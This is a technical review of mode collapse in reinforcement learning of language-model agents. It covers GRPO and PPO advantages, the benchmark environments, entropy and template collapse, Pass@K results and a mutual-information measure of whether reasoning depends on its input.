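# Mode collapse in reinforcement learning of language-model agents, and whether filtering the training tasks can delay it

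## How language-model agents are trained by reinforcement learning, and what collapse means

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in several turns. In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and an action, a program carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Such agents can search shopping sites, do chores in simulated homes and solve grid puzzles. Reinforcement learning trains them on their own attempts. The agent tries a task, a rule scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make output like the high-scoring attempts more likely.

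Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output in each situation. Mode collapse occurs when a policy narrows to a few behaviours. Performance sometimes falls afterwards.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT in 2022, which learned from human preferences between answers. DeepSeek-R1 later showed that rewards based on what a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct, substantially improve mathematical reasoning. Agent training has mostly adopted the algorithms used to train these two models, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization).

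### The training loop

Agent projects use much the same training loop. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of agent training released with its own software, runs it as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of tasks. A task is one starting situation, such as one puzzle layout.
2. The current policy attempts each task many times. One complete attempt, with the agent's reasoning, its actions and the environment's replies, is a rollout or trajectory. All the rollouts from one task form a group. They differ because the model samples its words at random.
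3. The environment gives each rollout a score, the reward.
4. The algorithm converts rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than expected.
5. The algorithm updates the model. It raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.
6. The updated policy goes back to the first step and produces new rollouts.

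In *RAGEN*, each pass uses 16 rollouts on each of eight tasks, and the trainer splits these 128 rollouts into four updates of 32. A run lasts 100 to 200 passes. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also uses 128 rollouts, but divides them into 16 tasks with eight rollouts each. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses the same split as Feng, Xue and colleagues for runs of 250 updates.

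The policy therefore generates its own training data. When a behaviour earns reward, the update makes it more probable, so it appears more often in the next batch and the alternatives appear less often. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, describes this as a feedback loop that ends in collapse. Collecting new rollouts less often could weaken the loop, but when Wang and colleagues reused one batch for five or ten updates, the agents learned more slowly and did worse on unfamiliar tasks than agents with fresh rollouts at every update.

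### A single answer and a long episode

PPO and GRPO became popular on single-turn problems. In a maths exercise the model reads a question *x*, writes an answer *y*, and a checker returns a reward *R*. Training tries to maximise the average reward over questions from a dataset *D* and answers from the policy π with parameters θ:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

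Yang and colleagues point out that each new token is added to the text so far, so all the randomness in the process comes from the model's choice of tokens.

An agent's episode is longer, and the environment takes part in it. From a starting state *s*₀ the agent takes an action *a*₀, receives a reward *r*₀ and a new state *s*₁, and carries on until it finishes or reaches a limit of *K* turns. The whole sequence is the trajectory τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *r*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ). The objective becomes the average total reward of trajectories:

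$$J_{\text{trajectory}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M,\; \tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)]$$

*M* is the environment, meaning its states, the actions it allows, and the rules that produce the next state and the reward. Wang and colleagues call training on this objective StarPO (State-Thinking-Actions-Reward Policy Optimization). In StarPO, reasoning, actions and feedback are all parts of one trajectory, and either PPO or GRPO can update the policy.

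The reward often comes late, which makes it hard for the algorithm to determine which tokens deserve credit. Feng and colleagues note that an episode in a simulated home can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, with a signal of success or failure only at the end. The environment may also be random, so that a good plan fails or a poor one succeeds by luck.

Late reward can reinforce bad reasoning even without luck. *RAGEN* shows a three-turn puzzle rollout in which the agent's stated plan includes pushing the target, which the rules do not allow. The moves still bring the box to the right square and earn a positive reward, so the update strengthens the mistaken reasoning along with the moves.

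### From rewards to advantages

GRPO uses the group's own average as the expected score. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *R*₁ to *R*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, the square root of the reward variance. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage.

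Take a group of four rollouts in which one succeeds, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure; their average is 0.1875, and its square root is about 0.433. The success gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73. Each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update pushes the one successful rollout up strongly and the three failures down more gently, and the four advantages sum to zero. (Some software divides by *G* − 1 when it computes the variance. The advantages are then 1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs and proportions.)

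If all four rollouts score the same, whether they all succeeded or all failed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns from a task only while its attempts at that task earn different scores.

Feng and colleagues warn that dividing by the standard deviation can give groups with low variance disproportionately large updates. Suppose four rollouts fail and one also loses a tenth of a point for a malformed action, so that the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.1. The formula gives 0.58 to the first three and −1.73 to the last. These are the same magnitudes as before, even though no rollout solved the task. Feng and colleagues also test a version without the division. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of research agents that make 75 or more tool calls, leaves out the division as well and compares each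 rollout with the average of the others. Two rollouts with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 then get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while two whose rewards differ by 0.02 get only +0.02 and −0.02.

PPO gets its expected score from a second model, the critic, which it trains to predict how much reward will follow from any point in a rollout. The advantage measures how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted, and it can differ from token to token. The critic uses extra memory and computing time, and its predictions can be wrong, especially where similar-looking situations end very differently. Under PPO, rollouts with equal rewards can still have nonzero advantages. If all four rollouts succeed but the critic predicted that only half would, all four have positive advantages.

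Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token, the algorithm divides the token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated the rollout. With the usual setting of 0.2, moving a token's probability further brings no gain once it has risen by 20 per cent in a good rollout or fallen by 20 per cent in a bad one. Some researchers raise the upper limit to 0.28 and keep the lower one at 0.2, which gives previously rare outputs more room to become more likely.

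The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The entropy bonus encourages the policy to keep its choice of tokens random. Neither term depends on whether a rollout succeeded. Under GRPO, when all rollouts in a group receive equal rewards, their advantages are zero, so the group affects the model only through these two terms, if the trainer uses them. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 study, bases its explanation of one form of collapse on this imbalance between the reward signal and the two terms.

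### The test environments

Much of the evidence on collapse in agents comes from a few small environments. The rules below for Bandit, Sokoban and FrozenLake come from *RAGEN*. The rules for WebShop and ALFWorld come from Feng and colleagues, and *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses the same rewards.

| Environment | Task | Limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose one of two named arms, such as Dragon and Phoenix | One turn | Safe arm: always 0.15. Risky arm: 1 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 |
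| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a small grid; the agent cannot pull them | 5 turns, 10 actions | +10 for finishing, +1 for each box on a target, −1 for each box off target, −0.1 per action |
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid of slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole | 5 turns, 10 actions | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |
| WebShop | Search a simulated shop and buy a product that fits a request | 15 steps | 10 for success, 0 for failure, −0.1 for an invalid action |
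| ALFWorld | Carry out household chores through text commands | 50 steps | 10 for success, 0 for failure, −0.1 for an invalid action |

Each environment tests something different. In Bandit, the risky arm has the higher average reward (0.25 against 0.15), but the safe arm beats it in three pulls out of four, so an agent that favors the arm that wins more often settles on the wrong one. Sokoban requires planning ahead, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. WebShop has more than a million products, and ALFWorld has 4,639 task instances of six types. In both, a model can use what it already knows about everyday life.

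The FrozenLake results in *RAGEN* and *RAGEN-2* come from quite different games. In *RAGEN*, the agent's intended move happens only one time in three, and otherwise the agent slips to the side. In the standard version in *RAGEN-2*, the intended move happens 98 per cent of the time. The WebShop reward also differs between papers. *RAGEN-2* scores a purchase by how well it matches the request, whereas Feng and colleagues reward only full success.

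These rules affect any method that relies on the spread of rewards. An even split between success and failure produces a variance 100 times larger in ALFWorld than in FrozenLake, because the reward for success is 10 in ALFWorld and 1 in FrozenLake. Small penalties also keep a group's variance slightly above zero when all its rollouts have the same outcome. In Sokoban, for example, two solutions of different lengths receive different rewards.

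Luck can also make rewards vary when the agent's choices don't. If an agent pulls the risky Bandit arm in all four rollouts of a group, the most likely result is a single payout, which gives the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 from the worked example. GRPO then makes the wording of the rollout that paid out more likely and the wording of the other three less likely, even though all four made the same choice. An agent that always pulls the safe arm earns 0.15 every time, so its group's rewards have no variance. Both agents have narrowed completely onto one action, but the narrowing is visible only in the second agent's rewards.

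### Four things called collapse

Reports of narrowing are older than the work on agents. *RAGEN-2* cites two papers from 2024, one by Kirk and colleagues on how training from human feedback affects a model's diversity and one by O'Mahony and colleagues on mode collapse in fine-tuned models. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO. Its entropy, a measure of randomness in the choice of the next token, fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. Narrowing can also occur without reinforcement learning. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) finds that ordinary supervised training on board games makes models more accurate and less varied, and that they often lose more variety than the gain in accuracy requires.

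In agents the word "collapse" covers at least four changes.

Collapse can mean that the agent takes **fewer distinct actions**, making the same moves each time it is given the same task. This can happen even when the agent works well. Feng and colleagues counted how often the same situation recurred across the eight rollouts of a group in ALFWorld. By the 140th iteration, most counts were between six and eight, which suggests that the eight attempts were following nearly the same path. The success rate was above 80 per cent. They interpreted this as a coherent and robust policy, which is a fair reading for a household chore with one sensible solution. The same pattern would be a loss if there were a better route that the agent no longer tried.

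**Entropy collapse** is a fall in the randomness of a model's text until it answers each input in nearly the same way every time. The model often takes fewer distinct actions as well, but the two don't always occur together, because many different sentences can lead to the same action. *State-OPD* (2026) measured the link in ALFWorld by sampling 16 responses to the same history at each turn of 64 rollouts. All 16 actions were the same in 88.5 per cent of the sets when only the action was resampled, and in 44.3 per cent when the reasoning was resampled too. Much of the variety in an agent's actions thus comes from variety in its reasoning.

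Losing randomness matters more in long episodes. Tai and colleagues argue that an early choice in a 75-turn search decides which sources the agent will ever see, so a modest loss of randomness per step can rule out a large part of the search. They define collapse as entropy that keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. A fall in entropy alone doesn't count, since a policy should grow more certain as it learns.

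An agent's reasoning can keep varying in wording but stop depending on the problem, which Wang and colleagues call template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. For example, an agent might write a differently worded plan for every Sokoban layout, with each plan generic enough to fit any of them. Entropy can stay high throughout because it measures variation among answers to one input, not whether different inputs get different answers. Conversely, a policy that gives one fixed, correct answer to each puzzle has low entropy even though its reasoning still depends on the input. Outside agent work, *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a translation model trained by reinforcement learning alone produced very similar reasoning across 15 subject areas, with a mean similarity score of 0.89, against 0.51 for the paper's own method.

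Detached reasoning may not lower the success rate, at least for a while. The reward usually depends on the outcome, and an agent may be able to earn it through simple habitual actions, whatever its reasoning text contains. *RAGEN-2* therefore treats decay in reasoning and decay in behaviour as separate processes, and notes that reasoning may decay first.

**Falling success** means that the agent gets worse at its tasks. This matters most to users, and it can happen when the text becomes too random as well as when it becomes less random. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained a small model with GRPO to answer questions from documents. Its score on a 0-to-1 scale reached 0.430 at step 50 but was zero by step 150, while its output turned into garbled text with very high entropy. Every rollout then received the minimum reward of −2, so all advantages were zero and the rewards could no longer help the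 model recover. Dou used groups of only two rollouts, which tie far more easily than groups of eight or 16, so larger groups may not get stuck as quickly.

Some terms in the literature cover several of these changes at once. *RAGEN* (Wang et al.) uses "Echo Trap" for a collapse in which the model repeats reasoning that earned reward earlier, rewards vary less, and the updates later jump suddenly in size. A claim that a method "prevents collapse" therefore means little unless it specifies which measurements stayed healthy.

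One proposed remedy, reward-variance filtering, is to run the rollouts as usual, rank the tasks by the spread of their rewards, and update the model only on those with the largest spread. This might help if groups with equal or nearly equal rewards contribute little beyond noise and the effects of the KL and entropy terms. The open questions are whether filtering delays collapse, in which of the four senses, and whether the remaining tasks are varied enough to keep the agent from narrowing in some other way.

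## What training runs show when an agent collapses

*RAGEN*, by Wang and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how agents fare without a filter. The team trained models from the open Qwen2.5 family, using one with half a billion parameters on the three symbolic tasks (Bandit, Sokoban and FrozenLake) and one with three billion on WebShop. The symbolic runs lasted up to 200 passes and the WebShop runs 100, because WebShop's long pages made training slow. The collapses happened even though the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which ought to slow narrowing, were both active, each with a small weight of 0.001.

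On Bandit and Sokoban, agents trained with either PPO or GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, but those trained with PPO collapsed later and reached higher scores. On FrozenLake, PPO collapsed while GRPO stayed more stable. On WebShop, both algorithms kept improving.

Wang and colleagues suggest reasons for each difference. PPO's critic may smooth out the reward signal in Bandit and Sokoban, but on slippery ice the outcome is so hard to predict that the critic may add noise. In WebShop, the model already knows the language of shopping and earns high rewards from the start. These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them separately. WebShop also used a model six times larger and a run half as long, which stopped at pass 100. One Bandit run broke down only around pass 170, and the WebShop run was too short to show a collapse that late.

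### The order of the warning signs

Wang and colleagues tracked four quantities through each run. The mean reward and the gradient norm (the size of the parameter change computed from a batch) show the collapse itself. The spread of rewards within groups and the entropy of the output were their candidates for early warning signs. The table gives the timing, in training steps, for the three PPO runs on symbolic tasks.

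| PPO run | Reward spread | Mean reward | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Falls sharply at 40 | Falls at 90 | 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest near 70 | Peaks near 120 | 170 |
| Sokoban | Falls near 10 | Falls near 10 | 110 |

In FrozenLake and Bandit, the spread fell about 50 steps before the mean reward did. In Sokoban, both fell together almost immediately. A falling spread is therefore worth watching for, but it gave early warning in only two of the three runs.

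Wang and colleagues regard a gradient spike as the point after which recovery becomes unlikely, because small parameter changes can then shift the loss drastically. But the spike is unlikely to be what starts the collapse, since in Sokoban it came about 100 steps after the reward had fallen.

The FrozenLake run is the clearest case of early warning, and simple arithmetic shows how the spread of rewards can fall while the mean stays steady. The reward in FrozenLake is either 1 or 0. If an agent solves every map half the time, its mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation within each group is also about 0.5. If it instead always solves half of the maps and never solves the rest, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation within every group is zero. A falling spread at a steady mean therefore suggests that the agent's result on each map is becoming fixed, as either success or failure.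 Slippery ice rules out the extreme case, but an agent can drift towards it.

The Bandit trough is harder to interpret because its timing in the table fits ordinary learning as well as it fits an early warning of collapse. The standard deviation of rewards is zero while an agent keeps pulling the safe arm and about 0.43 once it keeps pulling the risky one. Wang and colleagues describe Bandit agents as learning to pull the safe arm early on and moving to the risky arm later. Such an agent's reward spread would be lowest shortly before its reward peaked, even without a collapse.

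Entropy was also ambiguous. *RAGEN* lists a drop in entropy as one sign of the Echo Trap, its name for collapse onto reasoning that earned reward before. But entropy also declined steadily in one of the healthier runs, GRPO on FrozenLake. In the GRPO runs that collapsed, on Bandit and Sokoban, entropy rose rapidly or swung erratically, so in these runs an unsteady entropy curve was a worse sign than a falling one.

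### What the Bandit agent wrote

Samples of the agent's reasoning show the narrowing. Before training, they included speculation about the names of the two arms. One linked the dragon to patience, strength and reliability and the phoenix to speed, agility and creativity. Another gave reasons why Phoenix would probably have the higher average reward. All three samples that Wang and colleagues print from step 150 choose Dragon in nearly the same words, such as "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon". One mentions an analysis of both arms but contains none.

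Dragon, the risky arm, has the higher average reward, so the agent's choice was correct even though its reasoning had become a formula. Someone watching only the rewards would have seen nothing wrong. With one pair of arms and one right answer, a memorised sentence is enough. The example therefore cannot show template collapse, in which reasoning stops depending on the problem, because the problem hardly varied.

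### Shorter reasoning: collapse or efficiency?

The agents also wrote less as training went on. *RAGEN* gives the average length of the reasoning in tokens:

| Task | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 |
| Bandit | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Bandit with counter-intuitive payoffs | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 |

In Sokoban, the agent's reasoning became 71 per cent shorter, with nearly all of the drop in the first 100 steps. The third row comes from a version of Bandit in which the arm whose name suggests risk and high reward is no longer the one that gives them. The agent kept more of its reasoning in that version. Wang and colleagues do not state whether these runs used their filter.

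The pattern recurs in *RAGEN-2* (April 2026), which reports that output shrank in eight training runs and calls this a behavioural signature of template collapse. The runs cover seven environments, although the paper counts eight because it includes Sokoban twice, once with filtering and once without. The environments include robot manipulation, navigation, drawing with code and two tests of spatial reasoning. On one of those tests, VSI-Bench, output length fell by 66 per cent. Output also shrank in the filtered Sokoban run. If shorter output meant collapse, filtering did not prevent it in that run, even though the paper reports better success with the filter.

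The agents were plausibly cutting only unnecessary reasoning, since their long early reasoning evidently contributed little. Wang and colleagues trained some Sokoban agents to answer without reasoning, using the stabilised version of their method, which includes the filter. These agents solved 20.73 per cent of ordinary puzzles, compared with 21.48 per cent for agents that reasoned. On puzzles drawn with unfamiliar symbols, they solved 26.17 per cent, compared with 18.75 per cent for agents that reasoned.

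Mastery of the game does not explain the agent's shorter reasoning, because it still fails about four puzzles in five. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on solutions found by a search program solved 74.6 per cent, so better planning could be learned, but training with the reward did not produce it. Reasoning did help in Bandit. Agents trained on one pair of professions as arm names picked the better arm in a new pair 100 per cent of the time when they reasoned and 81.25 per cent when they did not. With the payoffs reversed, the figures were 67.58 and 56.25 per cent.

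The training formula can also affect length on its own. The formula in *RAGEN* averages each rollout's update over its tokens, so it reinforces each token in a short success more than each token in a long one, and penalizes each token in a long failure less than each token in a short one. Depending on the balance of successes and failures, the agent's text could get shorter even if the reasoning it dropped was useful.

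The length of an agent's reasoning alone doesn't show whether the agent has collapsed or become more efficient. Ninety tokens that refer to the actual position of the box are better than 300 that would fit any puzzle. *RAGEN-2* tries to detect the difference with mutual information, which measures how much information the reasoning contains about the problem that produced it.

### Collapse in other groups' runs

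Other groups have reported similar trouble with different models and tasks. In some of their reports behaviour becomes rigid, and in the rest the output becomes less orderly.

*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before *RAGEN*, described "thought collapse" in agents that work from images. In its main test, a card game, the agent sees four playing cards and builds a formula equal to 24, one number or operator at a time. It earns 10 points for a correct formula and loses 1 for an illegal move or a wrong result. After PPO training on these rewards, the agent produced the same thought, that it should append a 10, for different cards and half-finished formulas. Many of the resulting moves were illegal.

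Wei and colleagues saw the same decline in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and doubling training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps did not prevent it. The success rate also fell during training in ALFWorld, where they removed the usual text descriptions and left only images. Collapse was rare in simpler card games that take about five moves. In one of these games, Numberline, the same kind of training raised the success rate from 59.5 to 90.5 per cent.

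The agent in the difficult game, however, was weak from the beginning. It succeeded 3 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 2.5 per cent after. Its collapse is closer to that of an agent that almost never found a reward and settled into a habit than to the loss of a working skill.

Rigid behaviour can also appear within a single episode. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, show a trained ALFWorld agent stuck in two loops, which they describe as confident but unproductive. In one, the agent repeats an invalid action and gets the same error message until it runs out of steps. In the other, its reasoning ignores what it currently sees, and it walks back and forth between the fridge and the microwave without finishing the chore.

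Unlike the near-identical paths that Feng and colleagues saw among successful ALFWorld agents, these loops repeat a useless step within one attempt and waste the whole episode. Repeating a good route across attempts can be harmless. The fridge example shows an agent only after training, so it does not establish that training created the loop, which an untrained model might also fall into.

Two other studies found disorder rather than the repetition expected from the Echo Trap. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Episodes ran for more than 30 turns, with a reward only at the end. (These are not the Xu and Zhao who measured entropy collapse in a maths model.) Under PPO, entropy swung widely while the reward stagnated. Xu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main problem in such training is uncontrolled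 entropy rather than entropy collapse.

Their explanation is that one set of parameters governs every turn, so a change that makes the agent explore more in early turns also affects its later ones. As evidence, they report that giving early turns a larger entropy bonus than late ones hardly changed the entropy curves. Not all multi-turn training had this problem, however. In ScienceWorld, with the same seven-billion-parameter model, PPO reached 64.6 per cent success on familiar tasks by the higher of the paper's two measures, and GRPO reached 93.8 per cent.

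The algorithms rank differently again for agents that answer questions with a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe PPO as comparatively stable in this setting and GRPO as prone to collapse. They tracked the probability that the model assigned to its own correct rollouts, which ought to rise as training reinforces them. At first this probability stayed flat while rewards grew. It declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120, while rewards kept growing. After step 120 it dropped sharply, gradients surged and the reward fell.

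Entropy rose slowly and then sharply before the collapse, while response length and the share of valid searches stayed almost constant. The agents eventually produced random, nonsensical tokens. This resembles the garbled output in Dou's run and is the opposite of the uniform sentences in Bandit.

Deng and colleagues also traced a possible mechanism. By step 140, about 60 per cent of failed rollouts began with a search that found the same documents as a successful rollout. Because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, GRPO penalises those good searches along with the bad answers. To check the effect, they applied one GRPO update to groups of eight rollouts that contained both right and wrong answers. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct rollouts less likely for more than half of the questions. A reward-variance filter would tend to keep these mixed groups because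 their rewards are unequal.

### A study in which training raised the ceiling

If training narrows an agent, the agent should lose some solutions that the original model could have found by luck. Pass@K tests for this. It is the probability that at least one of *K* attempts at a task succeeds. With *n* recorded attempts, of which *c* succeeded, the usual estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

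The fraction is the chance that *K* attempts drawn from the record all failed. With two successes in ten attempts, Pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

A large *K* favours variety. For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) that solved each task on 5 per cent of attempts would solve about 34 per cent of the tasks with eight attempts and nearly all of them with 128. A narrowed agent that always solved 70 per cent of the tasks and never solved the others would stay at 70 per cent in both cases. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on single-turn problems mostly made existing solutions more frequent and did not extend the range of problems the base model could solve with many attempts.

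Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for multi-turn agents in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* Their trained models stayed ahead of the base models as *K* rose to 128, the highest value tested. They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, using 16 rollouts per task, and compared each with its base model on the same tasks: FrozenLake, writing programs with test feedback (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). The result also held with PPO and with the method of Feng and colleagues, for two other model families, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

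The advantage disappeared when the agents had fewer turns. The table gives Pass@8 in per cent for the base model and the GRPO-trained model, with the full number of turns and with a quarter as many.

| Task (full turn limit) | 4B, full | 4B, quarter | 8B, full | 8B, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 61.6 → 72.4 | 30.3 → 28.7 | 58.5 → 78.0 | 34.0 → 31.9 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 48.3 → 59.0 | 34.0 → 29.2 | 56.8 → 66.5 | 42.8 → 31.5 |
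| BFCL (24) | 26.4 → 30.2 | 3.0 → 2.5 | 37.8 → 45.0 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 33.5 → 46.0 | 23.1 → 23.1 | 40.8 → 49.4 | 29.8 → 27.0 |

Every trained model improved when it was allowed all its turns, but none did when it was allowed only a quarter of them. Some tasks can't be solved in so few turns, but Zhu and colleagues calculated how many still could be and found plenty of room for improvement.

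They placed both four-billion-parameter models in the same situations and scored each model's next action to see where the gains came from. The trained model did better in only 42.8 per cent of FrozenLake situations and 46.8 per cent of programming ones. After a deliberate error, it chose the better action in 65.7 per cent and 67.3 per cent of situations, respectively. Training had mostly taught these agents to recover from mistakes, which takes additional turns. On the programming task, the quality of single steps declined during training while the reward for whole episodes rose.

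This is consistent with the collapse reports, because the studies examined different things. Zhu and colleagues compared models that had improved in training with the same models before training, rather than tracking a run as it broke down. Their models were also larger than the half-billion-parameter agents in *RAGEN*, and their version of FrozenLake had no slippery ice and allowed 70 turns instead of five. Pass@K also measures only whether any attempt succeeds, not how many different ways the agent can succeed. An agent that always took the same successful route on each map would score perfectly despite having almost no variety in its behavior.

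The study counts against the broader claim that multi-turn reinforcement learning always leaves an agent with a subset of the base model's abilities. If these agents had specialised in some tasks and stopped solving others, the base models should have caught up by 128 attempts, as in the invented example. However, both models generated text with fairly low randomness and the least likely words excluded. A base model sampled more freely might have found more solutions, so the measured ceiling partly depends on these settings.

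### What the curves leave open

The reports above agree that collapse recurs. It has appeared in models from half a billion to 13 billion parameters, in text and in images, and under both main algorithms. But the reports are a poor guide to how often it happens. Most of the papers that describe collapse also propose a remedy, which looks more useful when the baseline breaks down, and a team whose ordinary run went smoothly has less reason to write about it.

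The curves are weaker evidence about causes. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), another study of search agents, lists three explanations from earlier work: numerical instability, rollouts unlike the text the model was trained on, and rewards that come too rarely over many turns. Deng and colleagues add a fourth, the penalty on good searches in failed rollouts. Any of the four could produce a run in which the reward rises, stalls and falls, with a gradient spike near the end.

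Falling reward spread may likewise be either a cause or a symptom of collapse. Groups with nearly equal rewards may cause collapse by giving the model too little useful signal, or the agent may already have settled into fixed behaviour, which makes its rewards nearly equal. The spread falls before the mean reward in both cases. Leaving the low-spread groups out of the update should delay collapse if they cause it, but should have little effect on its timing if they are only a symptom.

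## How collapse is measured, and why entropy can miss it

Most training software logs entropy, and in some runs it shows collapse clearly. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. But the failing runs reported by Dou and by Deng and colleagues ended with high entropy, and *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports rising entropy in four settings prone to collapse. In those settings, suppressing the tokens whose updates were expected to raise entropy most made training more stable, while suppressing those expected to lower it most brought collapse sooner.

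A trainer therefore can't treat either a rise or a fall in entropy as safe. Template collapse, in which reasoning stops depending on the problem, can also occur without lowering entropy.

### Variety within an input and across inputs

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues define the input *X* as everything in the model's context just before it reasons in a given turn, including its own earlier reasoning and actions. *Z* is the reasoning the model then writes in that turn, without the action.

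The entropy *H*(*Z*) is the total variety of the reasoning across all inputs. The conditional entropy *H*(*Z* | *X*) is the average variety that remains once the input is fixed:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z), \qquad H(Z \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_z p(z \mid x)\log_2 p(z \mid x)$$

The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the difference between them, which gives the identity

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

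With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits.

Suppose an agent faces four equally likely inputs and has two phrasings for each, none shared between inputs. It uses each of the eight phrasings one time in eight, so *H*(*Z*) is 3 bits. Once the input is known, only two equally likely phrasings remain, so *H*(*Z* | *X*) is 1 bit. The mutual information is the difference, 2 bits, which is exactly enough to identify one input out of four.

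Now suppose the agent uses the same eight phrasings for every input. *H*(*Z*) is still 3 bits, but knowing the input doesn't help predict the phrasing, so *H*(*Z* | *X*) is also 3 bits and the mutual information is zero. If an agent switched from the first habit to this one, its conditional entropy would triple. Someone watching only for a fall in entropy would think the run was healthy, even though the agent's reasoning no longer depended on the problem.

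Wang and colleagues name four regimes according to whether conditional entropy and mutual information are high or low. The table adds two simpler agents to the example so that there is one agent for each regime. All quantities are in bits.

| What the agent writes for the four inputs | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two phrasings of its own for each input | 3 | 1 | 2 | Diverse reasoning |
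| The same eight phrasings for every input | 3 | 3 | 0 | Template collapse |
| One phrasing of its own for each input | 2 | 0 | 2 | Compressed reasoning |
| One phrasing for every input | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

Wang and colleagues want diverse reasoning and regard compressed reasoning as faithful to the input but too deterministic. But compressed reasoning may be adequate for a puzzle with one good plan. The regimes are regions of a continuous plane, so an agent can drift partway from one to another.

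The identity also shows how an entropy bonus could do harm. The bonus rewards variety within each input, and if it raises *H*(*Z* | *X*) more than *H*(*Z*), mutual information falls by the difference.

### Matching each piece of reasoning to its input

Nobody can compute *I*(*X*;*Z*) exactly for reasoning that runs to hundreds of tokens, because there are too many possible texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test on rollouts the trainer has already collected.

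1. Take the *P* inputs in the batch and the *G* pieces of reasoning written for each. Their usual settings are eight inputs and 16 rollouts per input, which gives 128 pieces of reasoning.
2. Place each piece after every one of the *P* inputs in turn, and add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The model writes nothing new at this stage. With eight inputs this takes 1,024 scores.
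3. Check whether the input that actually produced the reasoning gives it the highest score.
4. Report the share of pieces that pass. This is the retrieval accuracy.

If $L_{i,k,j}$ is the score of the *k*-th piece of reasoning from input *i* when it follows input *j*, then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,i = \arg\max_j L_{i,k,j}\right]$$

A plan that mentions a box two squares left of its target might score −60 after its own puzzle and −85 after the others. A generic plan such as "Think carefully, then push the box to the target" might score between −30.2 and −30.0 after all eight puzzles, so chance decides which one scores highest. When all the reasoning is generic, accuracy falls to the chance rate of 1/*P*, which is 12.5 per cent for eight inputs and 1.56 per cent for 64.

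Retrieval accuracy ignores the size of the winning margin, so a single copied coordinate could be enough to pass. The continuous version of the measure uses the margin. It compares the score under the true input with the score under an even mixture of all the inputs, and divides by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\left(L_{i,k,i} - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_{i,k,j}}\right)$$

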